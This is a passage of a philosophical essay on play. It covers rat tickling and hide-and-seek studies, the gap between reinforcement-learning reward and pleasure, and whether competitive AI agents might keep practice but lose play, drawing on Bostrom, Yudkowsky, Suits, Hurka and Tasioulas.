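Rats also learned to expect tickling. In one experiment, a hand smelling of coffee followed each rat for 15 seconds before the tickling began, and the rats soon chirped at the hand itself. In a comparison group, the hand and the tickling came at separate times. These rats chirped more than untickled ones but showed no clear learning, which suggests general excitement caused only part of the effect.

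After 15 minutes of tickling, young rats played less with each other, as they do after a long play session. Holding them in a vibrating foam pillow did not reduce their play, so tickling seems to satisfy the same appetite as play.

Bright light and cat fur in the bedding greatly reduced the chirping. Eighteen hours without food didn't reduce it, and may have increased it slightly. Like the otters' juggling, this suggests that mild hunger doesn't suppress play the way fear does.

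In *"Laughing" rats and the evolutionary antecedents of human joy?* (2003), Panksepp and Burgdorf give a dozen reasons for concluding that rats laugh and enjoy the play that makes them do so, though they still treat this as a working hypothesis. *Nature* rejected an earlier report in 1997, after one reviewer called it an interesting idea with "some rather bad experiments". They admit that the chirps they interpret as laughter might be only a social signal found in rodents. They also note that people can laugh without mirth, since some neurological disorders cause fits of laughter that distress the patient. For this reason, they think that the chirps rats learn to make in anticipation may be a better guide to feeling than those that tickling provokes directly.

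The approach times alone show only that rats will work for tickling. The case that they feel joy is stronger because the different results fit together and because rats are related to us. Panksepp and Burgdorf suspect that joy arises in old parts of the brain, below the cortex, that all mammals share.

### Hide-and-seek, with tickling as the prize

The hide-and-seek experiment raised the narrower question of whether the rats liked the game or only the reward for playing it. Reinhold played with young rats in a room of about 30 square metres containing boxes and barriers. If she closed the rat's starting box, she hid and then opened the box by remote control so the rat could look for her. If she left the box open, it was the rat's turn to hide.

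According to *The Game That Made Rats Jump for Joy*, she taught the rats to seek by first standing in plain view and tickling any rat that came to her, then hiding partly, and later completely. She taught hiding in similar steps. She never rewarded the rats with food or water. Six rats learned to seek and five of them also learned to hide, though a later paper from the same laboratory gives the number of trained rats as four. According to Gizmodo, the other rat was the first animal in the study, and the team only taught it to seek.

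Gizmodo quotes two explanations from the team's paper. On the "shaped-to-play" hypothesis, the rats repeated whatever had earned them tickling. On the "play-to-play" hypothesis, they played because they enjoyed the game. The researchers preferred the second for four reasons:

- The rats looked as if they were having fun. They jumped about, teased the experimenter and called a lot, and they seemed tired by the end of a 20-trial session. Rats working for food are mostly silent and will do hundreds of trials.
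- They preferred opaque hiding boxes to transparent ones, as if they really wanted to hide.
- They tended to be silent when found, although a rat waiting for its reward should have been excited.
- They often ran away when found and hid again, which delayed the tickling.

The first reason is fairly weak, partly because running around a large room is more tiring than most laboratory tasks. The second is better. Jennifer Vonk, a psychologist outside the team, told Gizmodo that the rats might only have been seeking shelter, as rats do. But she acknowledged that they preferred opaque boxes more strongly when hiding, which a general liking for cover wouldn't explain.

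The rats made fewer 50 kHz calls when hiding than when seeking, and *Sex differences in 50 kHz call subtypes emitted during tickling-induced playful behaviour* takes this as a sign that calls help to coordinate play. A rat that keeps quiet while hiding may be enjoying itself and playing well, in which case counting calls isn't a reliable way to measure joy.

The most persuasive evidence is that the rats ran off and hid again, because a rat that only wanted to be tickled should have stayed where it was. However, the researchers also rewarded the rats by chasing them with a hand, so a rat that ran off may have been trying to get chased. In that case, it was choosing between two rewards rather than delaying one.

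If the researchers applied the skip test by tickling a rat until it had had enough, and it then refused to hide, that wouldn't show that it had been hiding only to get tickled, since tickling also reduces rats' play with each other. The tickling was itself a kind of play. Even if the shaped-to-play hypothesis is right, the rats were doing something playful, though they did one part of it (hiding) for the sake of another (being tickled).

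Vonk suggested two further experiments. One would replace the person with a doll, to test whether the rats' behaviour depends on a live partner. The other would test whether trained rats play the game with each other. If the rats took turns hiding with no one there to tickle them, the training would explain much less of their behaviour. The team itself wrote that its evidence favours the play-to-play hypothesis "tentatively, but not conclusively".

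The researchers also recorded from the rats' brains. In *Unsupervised discovery of behaviorally relevant brain states in rats playing hide-and-seek*, Bagi, Brecht and Sanguinetti-Scheck (2022) reanalysed the activity of 176 neurons from 13 sessions with four rats. A statistical model sorted the activity into recurring states without any information about the game. Many of the states matched phases of the game, such as when the rat sat in the closed box or was carried back to it in the experimenter's hand.

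The rats' brain activity differed between the stages of the game, but this doesn't show whether the rats enjoyed them. The recordings came from the prefrontal cortex, which neuroscientists associate with planning and decisions. Panksepp and Burgdorf looked for the source of joy in the thalamus and midbrain.

### "Rewarding" for a rat and for a training algorithm

Tickling made the rats run to the hand faster, and reward in reinforcement learning also makes a system more likely to repeat an action. Neuroscientists model animal learning with much the same mathematics. These similarities can make a high reward seem like a sign that the system is enjoying itself.

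A simple form of the calculation shows why this doesn't follow. After each action, many training algorithms change a setting by roughly

step size × (reward − average reward) × the setting's influence on that action

The last term measures how much a small increase in the setting would raise the action's probability (strictly, its logarithm). Suppose a robot stacks a block on half its attempts and drops it on the others. Engineers give it a reward of 1 for stacking and 0 for dropping, so the average reward is 0.5. The bracket is +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure, so training makes stacking more likely.

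Now the engineers subtract 10 from every reward. The robot gets −9 for stacking and −10 for dropping, with an average of −9.5. The differences from that average are still +0.5 and −0.5, so training changes the robot in the same way. If the number measured pleasure, the robot would have gone from a mildly pleasant life to a miserable one with no change in its behaviour. The subtraction does matter in other arrangements, for example if the robot can end an attempt early and so avoid further negative rewards. But it matters there because stopping early gives a higher total reward, which doesn't make −9 painful.

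The rat's reward is the tickling, which it can feel on its skin. It chirps when it expects tickling and seems to want less play once it has had enough, while fear dampens its response. The number used as an AI's reward need not have any of these effects.

Engineers could imitate more of the rat's pattern by giving a robot a variable that rises when it hasn't played for a while, falls during play and has less influence when its battery is low. The robot would then seem to have an appetite for play, and might have something that serves the same function. When we infer a feeling from such a pattern in a rat, we rely partly on the fact that rats share brain structures with us and that similar patterns in us come with feelings. The robot lacks those structures, so the same pattern would be weaker evidence of feeling.

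The absence of a reward isn't evidence of enjoyment either. The island agents received no reward while juggling, which rules out one outside reason to juggle but doesn't show whether they enjoyed it.

### Can anything play without feeling it?

Burghardt left pleasure out of his one-sentence definition of play, and Cloos and colleagues leave open whether their agents experience "enjoyment, absorption, or fun". Some of the writers they cite do include pleasure. Jean Piaget, for example, described play as exercising actions "for no other purpose than the pleasure of functioning". An agent that acts without any outside purpose would also have to feel pleasure to meet that description.

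A behavioural definition lets researchers study play in bumblebees before anyone knows what bees feel. It also lets them use play as evidence about feeling, which would be circular if they had to establish feeling first. But under this definition, showing that a machine plays doesn't show whether it enjoys itself, which is what many people want to know.

In *Homo Ludens*, Huizinga inferred mind from play: "Animals play, so they must be more than merely mechanical things." *"Play" in Biological Life and Artificial Intelligence*, a master's dissertation in philosophy, also quotes his claim that play becomes possible only when an "influx of mind" breaks down the determinism of the universe.

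This argument can support opposite conclusions when applied to AI. If the island agents play, then by Huizinga's reasoning they are more than mechanical. But we know that they run on computers, so we could equally conclude that mechanical things can play and that his inference fails. To avoid this, Huizinga could say that only something with a mind can really play. We would then have to show that an agent has a mind before calling its behaviour play, so the behaviour could no longer serve as evidence of mind.

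The dissertation sides with the sceptics, arguing that it currently seems impossible for AI systems to "just play" because play is free, irrational and rooted in the life of a body, and can't be reduced to inputs and outputs. This fairly describes the play of animals we know, but it doesn't show that play requires a body, any more than it requires cells because all known players are made of them. The appeal to irrationality is also doubtful, since someone playing chess for fun at a club can reason carefully about every move.

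The philosopher Alva Noë goes further, writing in *Rage against the machine* that "computers don't actually do anything." In his view, they don't play or even compute, though we can play with them. He holds that to think is to resist, which no machine does. If he is right, the question of enjoyment never arises, because no machine plays, and AlphaZero doesn't practise either. Even then, an agent that drops its cubes as soon as the instructions allow still differs from one that keeps returning to them, and we would need another word for that difference.

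A kitten can play with a ball alone, so play doesn't require a partner who understands the game and cares about it. Someone might also argue that it does, and that a machine therefore can't play. On this view, chess against a computer is practice, like hitting a tennis ball against a wall, and not a match. This may be a good account of what a lonely chess player misses, but it excludes solitary play.

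At the other extreme, Ermanno Bencivenga holds that intelligence doesn't require consciousness, according to the publisher's description of his *Philosophy of (Artificial) Intelligence* (2026). On his account, intelligence arises wherever play can sustain and develop itself, whether in animal behaviour, ecosystems or cultures. Nobody supposes that an ecosystem feels enjoyment, so play in his sense presumably doesn't require consciousness either. But an ecosystem also has no motive for what happens in it, so a machine could play in this sense without doing anything for its own sake. Bencivenga's account therefore doesn't settle whether a machine could be "just playing".

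Straeubig (2019), in *Games, AI, and Systems*, imagines a future game-playing AI that doesn't depend on human-like consciousness and that would, among other things, draw its own distinction between play and what isn't play. This is worth looking for because it resembles what baboons do when they hold back after a play signal. Researchers could also observe it without deciding what the system feels.

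Whether play needs enjoyment is a separate question from whether it needs experience. Requiring enjoyment at every moment would be too strict. A chess player short of time may be tense and miserable for ten minutes, and a child who cries when caught may immediately demand another round, yet both can be playing throughout.

Whether play needs any experience at all is a harder question. Suppose a sleepwalking boy sits down at his train set and pushes an engine round the track. Many people would hesitate to say he was playing, which seems to support the view that play needs experience. But a sleepwalker may also not intend what he does, and that could be why they hesitate.

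To separate these explanations, we would need an agent that has aims and chooses among them but experiences nothing. Nobody knows whether such an agent is possible, though some AI systems may turn out to be examples. Our ordinary idea of play developed among people and animals that we took to have both aims and experience, so it probably doesn't settle whether such an agent could play. Judging the behaviour, the motive and the feeling separately is clearer than using the word "play" in a way that hides a disagreement about feeling.

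### What research on AI consciousness can add

Researchers often start from scientific theories of human consciousness and look for matching features in an AI system. If a theory holds that a mental state is conscious when its content is available throughout the brain, they look for a similar arrangement in the system. Based on another theory, they may check whether the system monitors its own states. A system with many such features is a better candidate for experience, but only to the extent that the theories are right. The theories disagree with one another, and some philosophers and scientists think that experience requires a living body. If it does, no list of such features would be enough.

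Even a convincing positive result would leave much of the question about play open. A system could have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, or enjoy some things but not juggling. It could also enjoy juggling without juggling for that reason.

Researchers can also examine what a model's reports depend on. A language model's statement that juggling is fun is weak evidence that it feels anything, since the model learned from human writing. A more informative test would be to change part of the model's internal activity without telling it and see whether its reports change accordingly. If they do, the model has some access to that activity, though the activity need not be a feeling.

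Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared shortly before an agent chose to juggle, and was weaker when someone assigned it the same juggling. Suppose also that when they suppressed the pattern, the agent could still juggle on request but stopped returning to it in its free time. The pattern would then be good evidence of a motive, unlike the states that Bagi and colleagues found in rats, which marked the stage a game had reached. In some ways it would resemble the chirps that rats make before tickling starts. Whether the pattern felt like anything to the agent would still depend on which theory of consciousness is right.

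## What is lost if practice survives and play does not

If engineers found a pattern of activity that made an agent juggle in its free time, they might remove it. Juggling uses computing time, and a company paying for that time would usually prefer an agent that practises only when practice improves its work. If most companies made that choice, the agents doing most of the world's work might practise a great deal but never play.

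An argument that this would be a loss has four premises:

1. Play brings benefits, such as learning and flexibility.
2. An agent can get the same benefits by scheduling exploration and practice, without valuing play.
3. Competition favours agents that get the benefits more cheaply.
4. People value play for itself as well as for its benefits.

If all four premises are true, a world of competitive agents could keep the benefits of play but lose what people valued in it. The second and third premises draw on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Philosophers of games have argued about the fourth for decades.

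### Human boredom and optimal exploration

Any agent with a long future has to divide its time between looking for better options and using the best one it has found. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that an intelligent agent could do this without the boredom that people feel at repetition. Boredom may have evolved because it made human ancestors explore, but people now want new experiences for their own sake. An agent without that desire would explore only to find better ways to reach its other goals. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would search hard for better methods at first, search less as the improvements got smaller, and then use its best method over and over.

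Suppose such a machine has 100 days and makes 100 paperclips a day. On any day it can stop production and do research instead. The first day of research permanently raises its output by 40 clips a day, the second by 20, the third by 10, halving each time. The fifth day of research gives up the 175 clips the machine would have made that day, but adds 2.5 clips a day for the remaining 95 days, or 237.5 in total. A sixth would lose 177.5 clips and add only 117.5. The machine therefore does research for five days, then makes paperclips the same way for the remaining 95.

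A machine with 10,000 days would do research for only 12 of them. The longer future makes a few more days of research worthwhile, but the share of time spent on research falls from 5 per cent to 0.12 per cent because little is left to discover. In a stable world, even practice might almost disappear. It would continue in a changing world, because old methods would stop working, but the machine would still explore only as much as was useful.

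Another of Yudkowsky's examples is closer to play. Aliens who don't mind repetition might spend their whole history on the most exciting level of the most exciting video game, perhaps while unconscious AI systems search for a better one. They could enjoy the level and play it for its own sake. But if every run was the same, their behaviour would not meet Burghardt's criterion that play is repeated without being rigidly the same each time.

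One objection is that many people seem happy with sameness. They take the same holiday every year or play the same racing game thousands of times. Yudkowsky answered that such lives only look repetitive from a distance, since the meals, journeys and conversations differ. This seems right about most people. In any case, liking novelty isn't the same as liking play. Ines has played chess every week for years, and she may be less interested in new things than a researcher who dislikes her job. Boredom is therefore a good example of how people can come to want something for its own sake that evolution favoured for its results, but we can learn little from it about play in particular.

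### What competition might remove

In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, Bostrom described futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates everything people care about. He returned to the worry in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). There he considered emulations, digital copies of human brains that could do a person's job. Owners could adjust the emulations' moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In a competitive economy, the emulations' happiness would therefore depend on which mood made them most productive.

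Most people in worldwide surveys describe themselves as happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Bostrom thinks we can infer little from this about emulations, because our dispositions suited hunter-gatherers. Cheerfulness may have spread partly because it showed others that a person was healthy and doing well, and employers might have no use for that signal. Perhaps joyful workers are also more prone to flights of fancy that employers don't want.

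Bostrom claims only that nobody knows how pleasant the emulations' lives would be. They could be very pleasant if "joyful eagerness" turned out to be the most productive state. He suggests that, further ahead, pleasure and pain might disappear because some other motivation system works better, and that the workers might not be conscious. He compares such a society to a Disneyland without children.

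Bostrom is asking here about mood at work, which isn't the same as play. A joyfully eager emulation might enjoy processing every invoice and never have a free minute to play, so enjoyment could survive even if play didn't.

A small difference in time spent could eliminate play if competition lasted long enough. Suppose two kinds of agent, players and schedulers, reinvest everything they earn. Players spend 5 per cent of their time on play, and their discoveries raise their output by 8 per cent. Schedulers make equally good discoveries in 2 per cent of their time. Each cycle multiplies the players' resources by 0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026, and the schedulers' by 0.98 × 1.08, or about 1.058. If the two groups start with equal resources, the schedulers have nearly five times as much after 50 cycles.

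If scheduled exploration finds only half as much, the schedulers' factor is 0.98 × 1.04, or about 1.019, and the players win instead. The third premise therefore has little force without the second, since competition removes play only if a schedule provides the same benefits with fewer resources.

Competition might also favour play for reasons other than learning. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, points out that evolution needs only heritable traits that affect how fast their bearers reproduce. Future AI systems that copy themselves would probably meet this condition. But he doesn't expect the competition to be purely hostile. Sexual selection might favour great artistic taste or benevolence, and selection between groups might favour loyalty and companionship. Selection could plausibly favour playfulness too,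 because playing together is a good way to find out whom to trust. But others can select only for the playfulness they see, which an agent could fake.

*The Selfish Machine* raises a different doubt about whether competition would work this way. When intelligent agents with foresight choose which AI systems to keep, the process resembles domestication more than natural selection, and even a ruthless market need not favour selfish traits. People bred dogs that still play as adults, so they could presumably choose playful AI systems too, but only if they wanted them. Parents might pay for a playful tutor, but an insurance company would probably not pay for a playful claims processor. The owners in Bostrom's scenario also have foresight, and they use it to choose whatever brings the best return.

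### Liking an activity as a cheap way to benefit from it

Perhaps the second premise is wrong because the easiest way to get the benefits of play is to enjoy it. Geana, Wilson and colleagues give this idea some support in *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem*, where they argue that an adaptive organism should value information independently of immediate reward, and that feelings such as curiosity and boredom may signal how valuable information is. On this account, human boredom may be closer to good exploration than Yudkowsky's contrast suggests.

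The planner with two options could calculate whether a try was worthwhile because someone had told it the odds. Outside such examples, an agent often doesn't know the odds or even the options. A girl damming a stream can't list in advance what she might learn about mud, but she doesn't have to if she just likes damming streams. Likewise, nobody could have scheduled an hour for the agents on the island to discover that a moving body adds speed to a throw, since the designers hadn't asked for that rule. But an hour scheduled for random throws might have revealed it too.

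A more serious problem is that Geana and colleagues' argument supports building curiosity into an agent, and an agent that values only information would fail the skip test, as the planner did. To support play, the argument would have to show that an agent does better if it likes the activity itself and carries on after it seems to have nothing left to learn.

That might sometimes be true, because an agent can be wrong about whether it has anything left to learn. Someone who keeps playing with a familiar tool may stumble on a use that a more efficient learner would have missed. But a player can also miss things, like the boy in Hutt's experiment who never found the buzzer. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches in AI systems for long enough to say which does better.

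Even if training is more efficient when an agent likes the activity, engineers can remove the liking before they sell the product. The reply is therefore more convincing for agents that have to keep learning things their makers can't predict than for agents with a fixed job.

The first premise is also uncertain, since kittens raised without toys grew up to hunt as well as those raised with them. But this doesn't make the loss of play less likely. If play brings few benefits, competitors have even more reason to drop it, though there would be fewer benefits for practice to preserve.

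### Suits's utopia

Even if the work still gets done, Suits would say that something is lost, because he thought play of a certain kind is what work is for. In *The Grasshopper*, he retells Aesop's fable in defence of the grasshopper, who plays all summer while the ant stores food. The Marginalian (2026) quotes him as calling work "self-defeating in principle". A prudent person gives up something good, such as leisure, only when it is necessary to get something better, such as survival. Ideally, they would never have to give up anything, so complete success would make prudence unnecessary.

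Suits imagines a utopia where people can instantly have anything they want, such as a beautiful house, as Thomas Hurka describes it in the New Statesman (2019). Suits argued that people there would mainly play games, because they would have no other reason to do anything difficult. One resident could order a house by telepathy but builds it by hand because carpentry takes more skill. Suits concluded that playing games is the ideal of existence.

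Suits also gave the Grasshopper a nightmare in which everyone is playing a game without knowing it, and each person the Grasshopper convinces of this ceases to exist. The fear is reasonable, since many people want their work to be necessary and wouldn't be consoled to learn that it was a good game.

Yorke argues that Suits's case for utopia fails by its own standards. The utopia requires a culture in which nobody does anything as a means to something else, and we can't imagine that culture well enough to know what its games would be like. We therefore have no good reason to accept that playing them would be the best possible life. Yorke still thinks the utopia is useful as an ideal for designing better games now.

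Ridge (2021) points out in *Games and the Good Life* that Suits's full definition of play requires the player to divert resources from instrumental uses. Nobody in Suits's utopia has any instrumental needs, so nobody there could play, even though they would play games all day. Dropping that condition removes the problem.

Suits's view supports the fourth premise more strongly than the argument needs. If he is right, a world full of agents that practise efficiently but never play would have lost the end that its perfected practice was meant to serve.

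### Is the value in the difficulty or in the play?

Hurka thinks Suits goes too far in calling games the supreme good, but agrees that playing them is good in itself. In the two parts of *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas give opposite explanations of why it is.

Hurka begins with the claim that achieving a difficult goal is good even if the goal is trivial, and he gives a rough way to count how good. Each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose someone wins a game by achieving two middle-level goals, each of which required two smaller ones. The four smallest goals are worth 1 unit each, the two in the middle 3 each, and the win 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated successes would be worth only 7. If she achieves the other six goals but narrowly loses the game, the total is 10.

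He adds a second good, which is loving something good for the property that makes it good. An amateur golfer accepts the rules partly because they make golf hard, so she does something valuable and also loves it for the difficulty that makes it valuable. A professional who cares only about money still achieves something valuable but doesn't love it for that reason.

An agent that practises without enjoying it is much like the professional. If it has aims and justified beliefs about how to reach them, it can achieve difficult things. Hurka even says that competing for market share can have significant worth if it requires a complex series of decisions, although it makes no moral difference which company's cola people drink. By this reasoning, an economy of tireless competing agents could contain a lot of value. He also thinks that a difficult activity is better in itself if it produces something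 good, so a practising agent that helps cure a disease would have a greater achievement than a chess champion. But a world with only practising agents would lack his second good.

Tasioulas, by contrast, argues that play is the main good internal to game-playing. As Ridge reports, he points to bingo, blind man's buff and factory workers kicking a ball about at lunch, which have little to do with achievement. He complains about "the invasion of play by the rhetoric of achievement".

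Tasioulas's main example is Joe, who counts the blades of grass on as many lawns as he can in a year. He counts by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day and remembers each total. He gets a sense of fulfilment but little pleasure. His goal is very difficult, yet Tasioulas thinks the counting is worth almost nothing. If Joe did it for fun in his spare time, with friends and an annual festival, it would be easier to admire his skill. Tasioulas concludes that overcoming a difficulty is valuable only when the activity is already good in some other way, and in games that other good is usually play.

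Joe's year of counting grass resembles a long training run. If Tasioulas is right, practice without play would have little value of its own, however impressive the results. But Ridge argues that other things, such as beauty or usefulness, can make an achievement valuable. A vaccine, unlike a count of the grass on a lawn, is something people need. Ridge's argument is a good defence of agents that practise for useful work, but it gives much less support to an agent that practises only to beat a rival's identical agent.

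Ridge also notices that keen players rarely mention achievement when they explain why they play. They are more likely to praise the beauty of the game or call it an engaging challenge. He defines play as unscripted activity that someone does for the fun of it, and thinks the fun helps explain why play is good in itself.

Hedonists go further and hold that only enjoyment is good in itself. On their view, Bostrom's joyfully eager emulations would lose nothing by never playing if they enjoyed their work as much as they would have enjoyed a game. This is a real challenge to the fourth premise, since people who say they value play might value only the pleasure it gives them.

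The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would stimulate a person's brain to give her the pleasure of any activity she liked. Many people wouldn't want to spend their lives in it. Hurka takes this to show that we want to actually do things and know the truth about the world. A hedonist can reply that people just find the machine creepy and might be very happy once inside. But the reluctance fits how people talk about play. Ines wants to play chess against someone, and she would be disappointed to learn that a game had been a convincing illusion.

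These views differ most clearly about two kinds of agent:

| | Practises without enjoying it | Plays without experiencing anything |
|---|---|---|
| **Suits** | Useful at best, and unnecessary in utopia | Could count as play, since he defines it by the agent's reasons and not its feelings |
| **Hurka** | May achieve something difficult, but doesn't love the difficulty | May achieve something and seek difficulty for itself, but takes no pleasure in it |
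| **Tasioulas** | Worth little unless something else makes the activity good | Unclear: the version of Joe's counting that he values includes enjoyment |
| **Ridge** | Can be a valuable achievement if it is useful or beautiful | Presumably impossible, since play is for fun |
| **Hedonists** | Worth nothing in itself | Worth nothing in itself |

None of these views holds that practice without enjoyment has everything that play has. Only Suits's view allows that an agent that experiences nothing could have nearly all of it, and he meant his utopia for people. So if the agents can't have experiences, restoring their playful habits may not restore much of what people valued.

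### Whose play would disappear?

People could keep playing regardless of what AI agents do, just as they kept playing chess after programs became better at it than any human. A dishwasher never plays, and nobody regards that as a loss. The same might be true of an office full of agents that only practise, and its former staff could even have more time for games.

Bostrom takes up this more hopeful possibility in *Deep Utopia* (2024). According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left*, he looks beyond a world without scarcity to a "post-instrumental" one, in which AI systems would be better than people even at looking after children. The article suggests that some groups already hint at how people might live. Aristocrats and bohemians enjoy the arts, monks and nuns turn inward, athletes devote themselves to sport, and retired people do a bit of everything.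 It also quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought nobody could look forward to an age of leisure "without a dread", because people have learned to strive and not to enjoy.

*Superintelligence* raises the fear that competition could become so intense that it leaves no room for play. The worry about a post-instrumental world is nearly the opposite, because so little effort would be needed that play might be all that remained, much as in Suits's utopia. The two worries can't both come true for the same people at the same time, but one group might have endless leisure while another had none.

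Schwitzgebel doubts that the leisurely world would last. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, he argues that some things stay scarce however good the technology is. Only one person can come first in a contest, and if one superintelligence wants to turn a mountain into sweets, ten thousand others may have their own plans for it. Once a single lineage begins to multiply exponentially, even those with no interest in reproducing have to compete with it for resources. He concludes that there would still be difficult and important things to strive for.

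That answers the worry about boredom but brings back the worry about competition. People can go on playing only while they have time, space and energy to spare. If they have to compete with agents that never take time off, they may lose their own free time. The harm would then be the loss of human leisure, and it would be just as great if the agents enjoyed all of their work.

Suppose accountants in two towns start using the same AI system. In one town, they work three days a week for the same pay, and the tennis club fills up. In the other, they work evenings to keep their jobs, and the club closes. The system's motives are the same in both towns, so they can't explain why the second has lost so much play. Someone who wanted to protect play there would do better to think about wages and working hours than about the system's design.

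The agents' motives matter more when the agents replace people, or once were people. Suppose a tennis player becomes an emulation, and her employer edits her a little each year. The first edit removes her wish to play on Sundays. The next makes her test a new program's features on a schedule instead of fooling about with it. After ten years she learns as fast as ever but wants only the next assignment. She no longer plays, though each edit may have looked like a minor improvement.

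Bostrom recommends that someone should be able to step in if things start to go badly, but with gradual changes like these, people would first have to notice them. If an agent already seemed to play, its developers could compare its free sessions before and after each update, giving it the same chance to stop and the same alternative activities each time. Suppose its scores at work and at learning new tasks stayed level while the time it chose to spend on its own games fell from 40 per cent to 5. It would have kept the benefits but probably lost the play, and developers could not detect that loss from its work scores alone.
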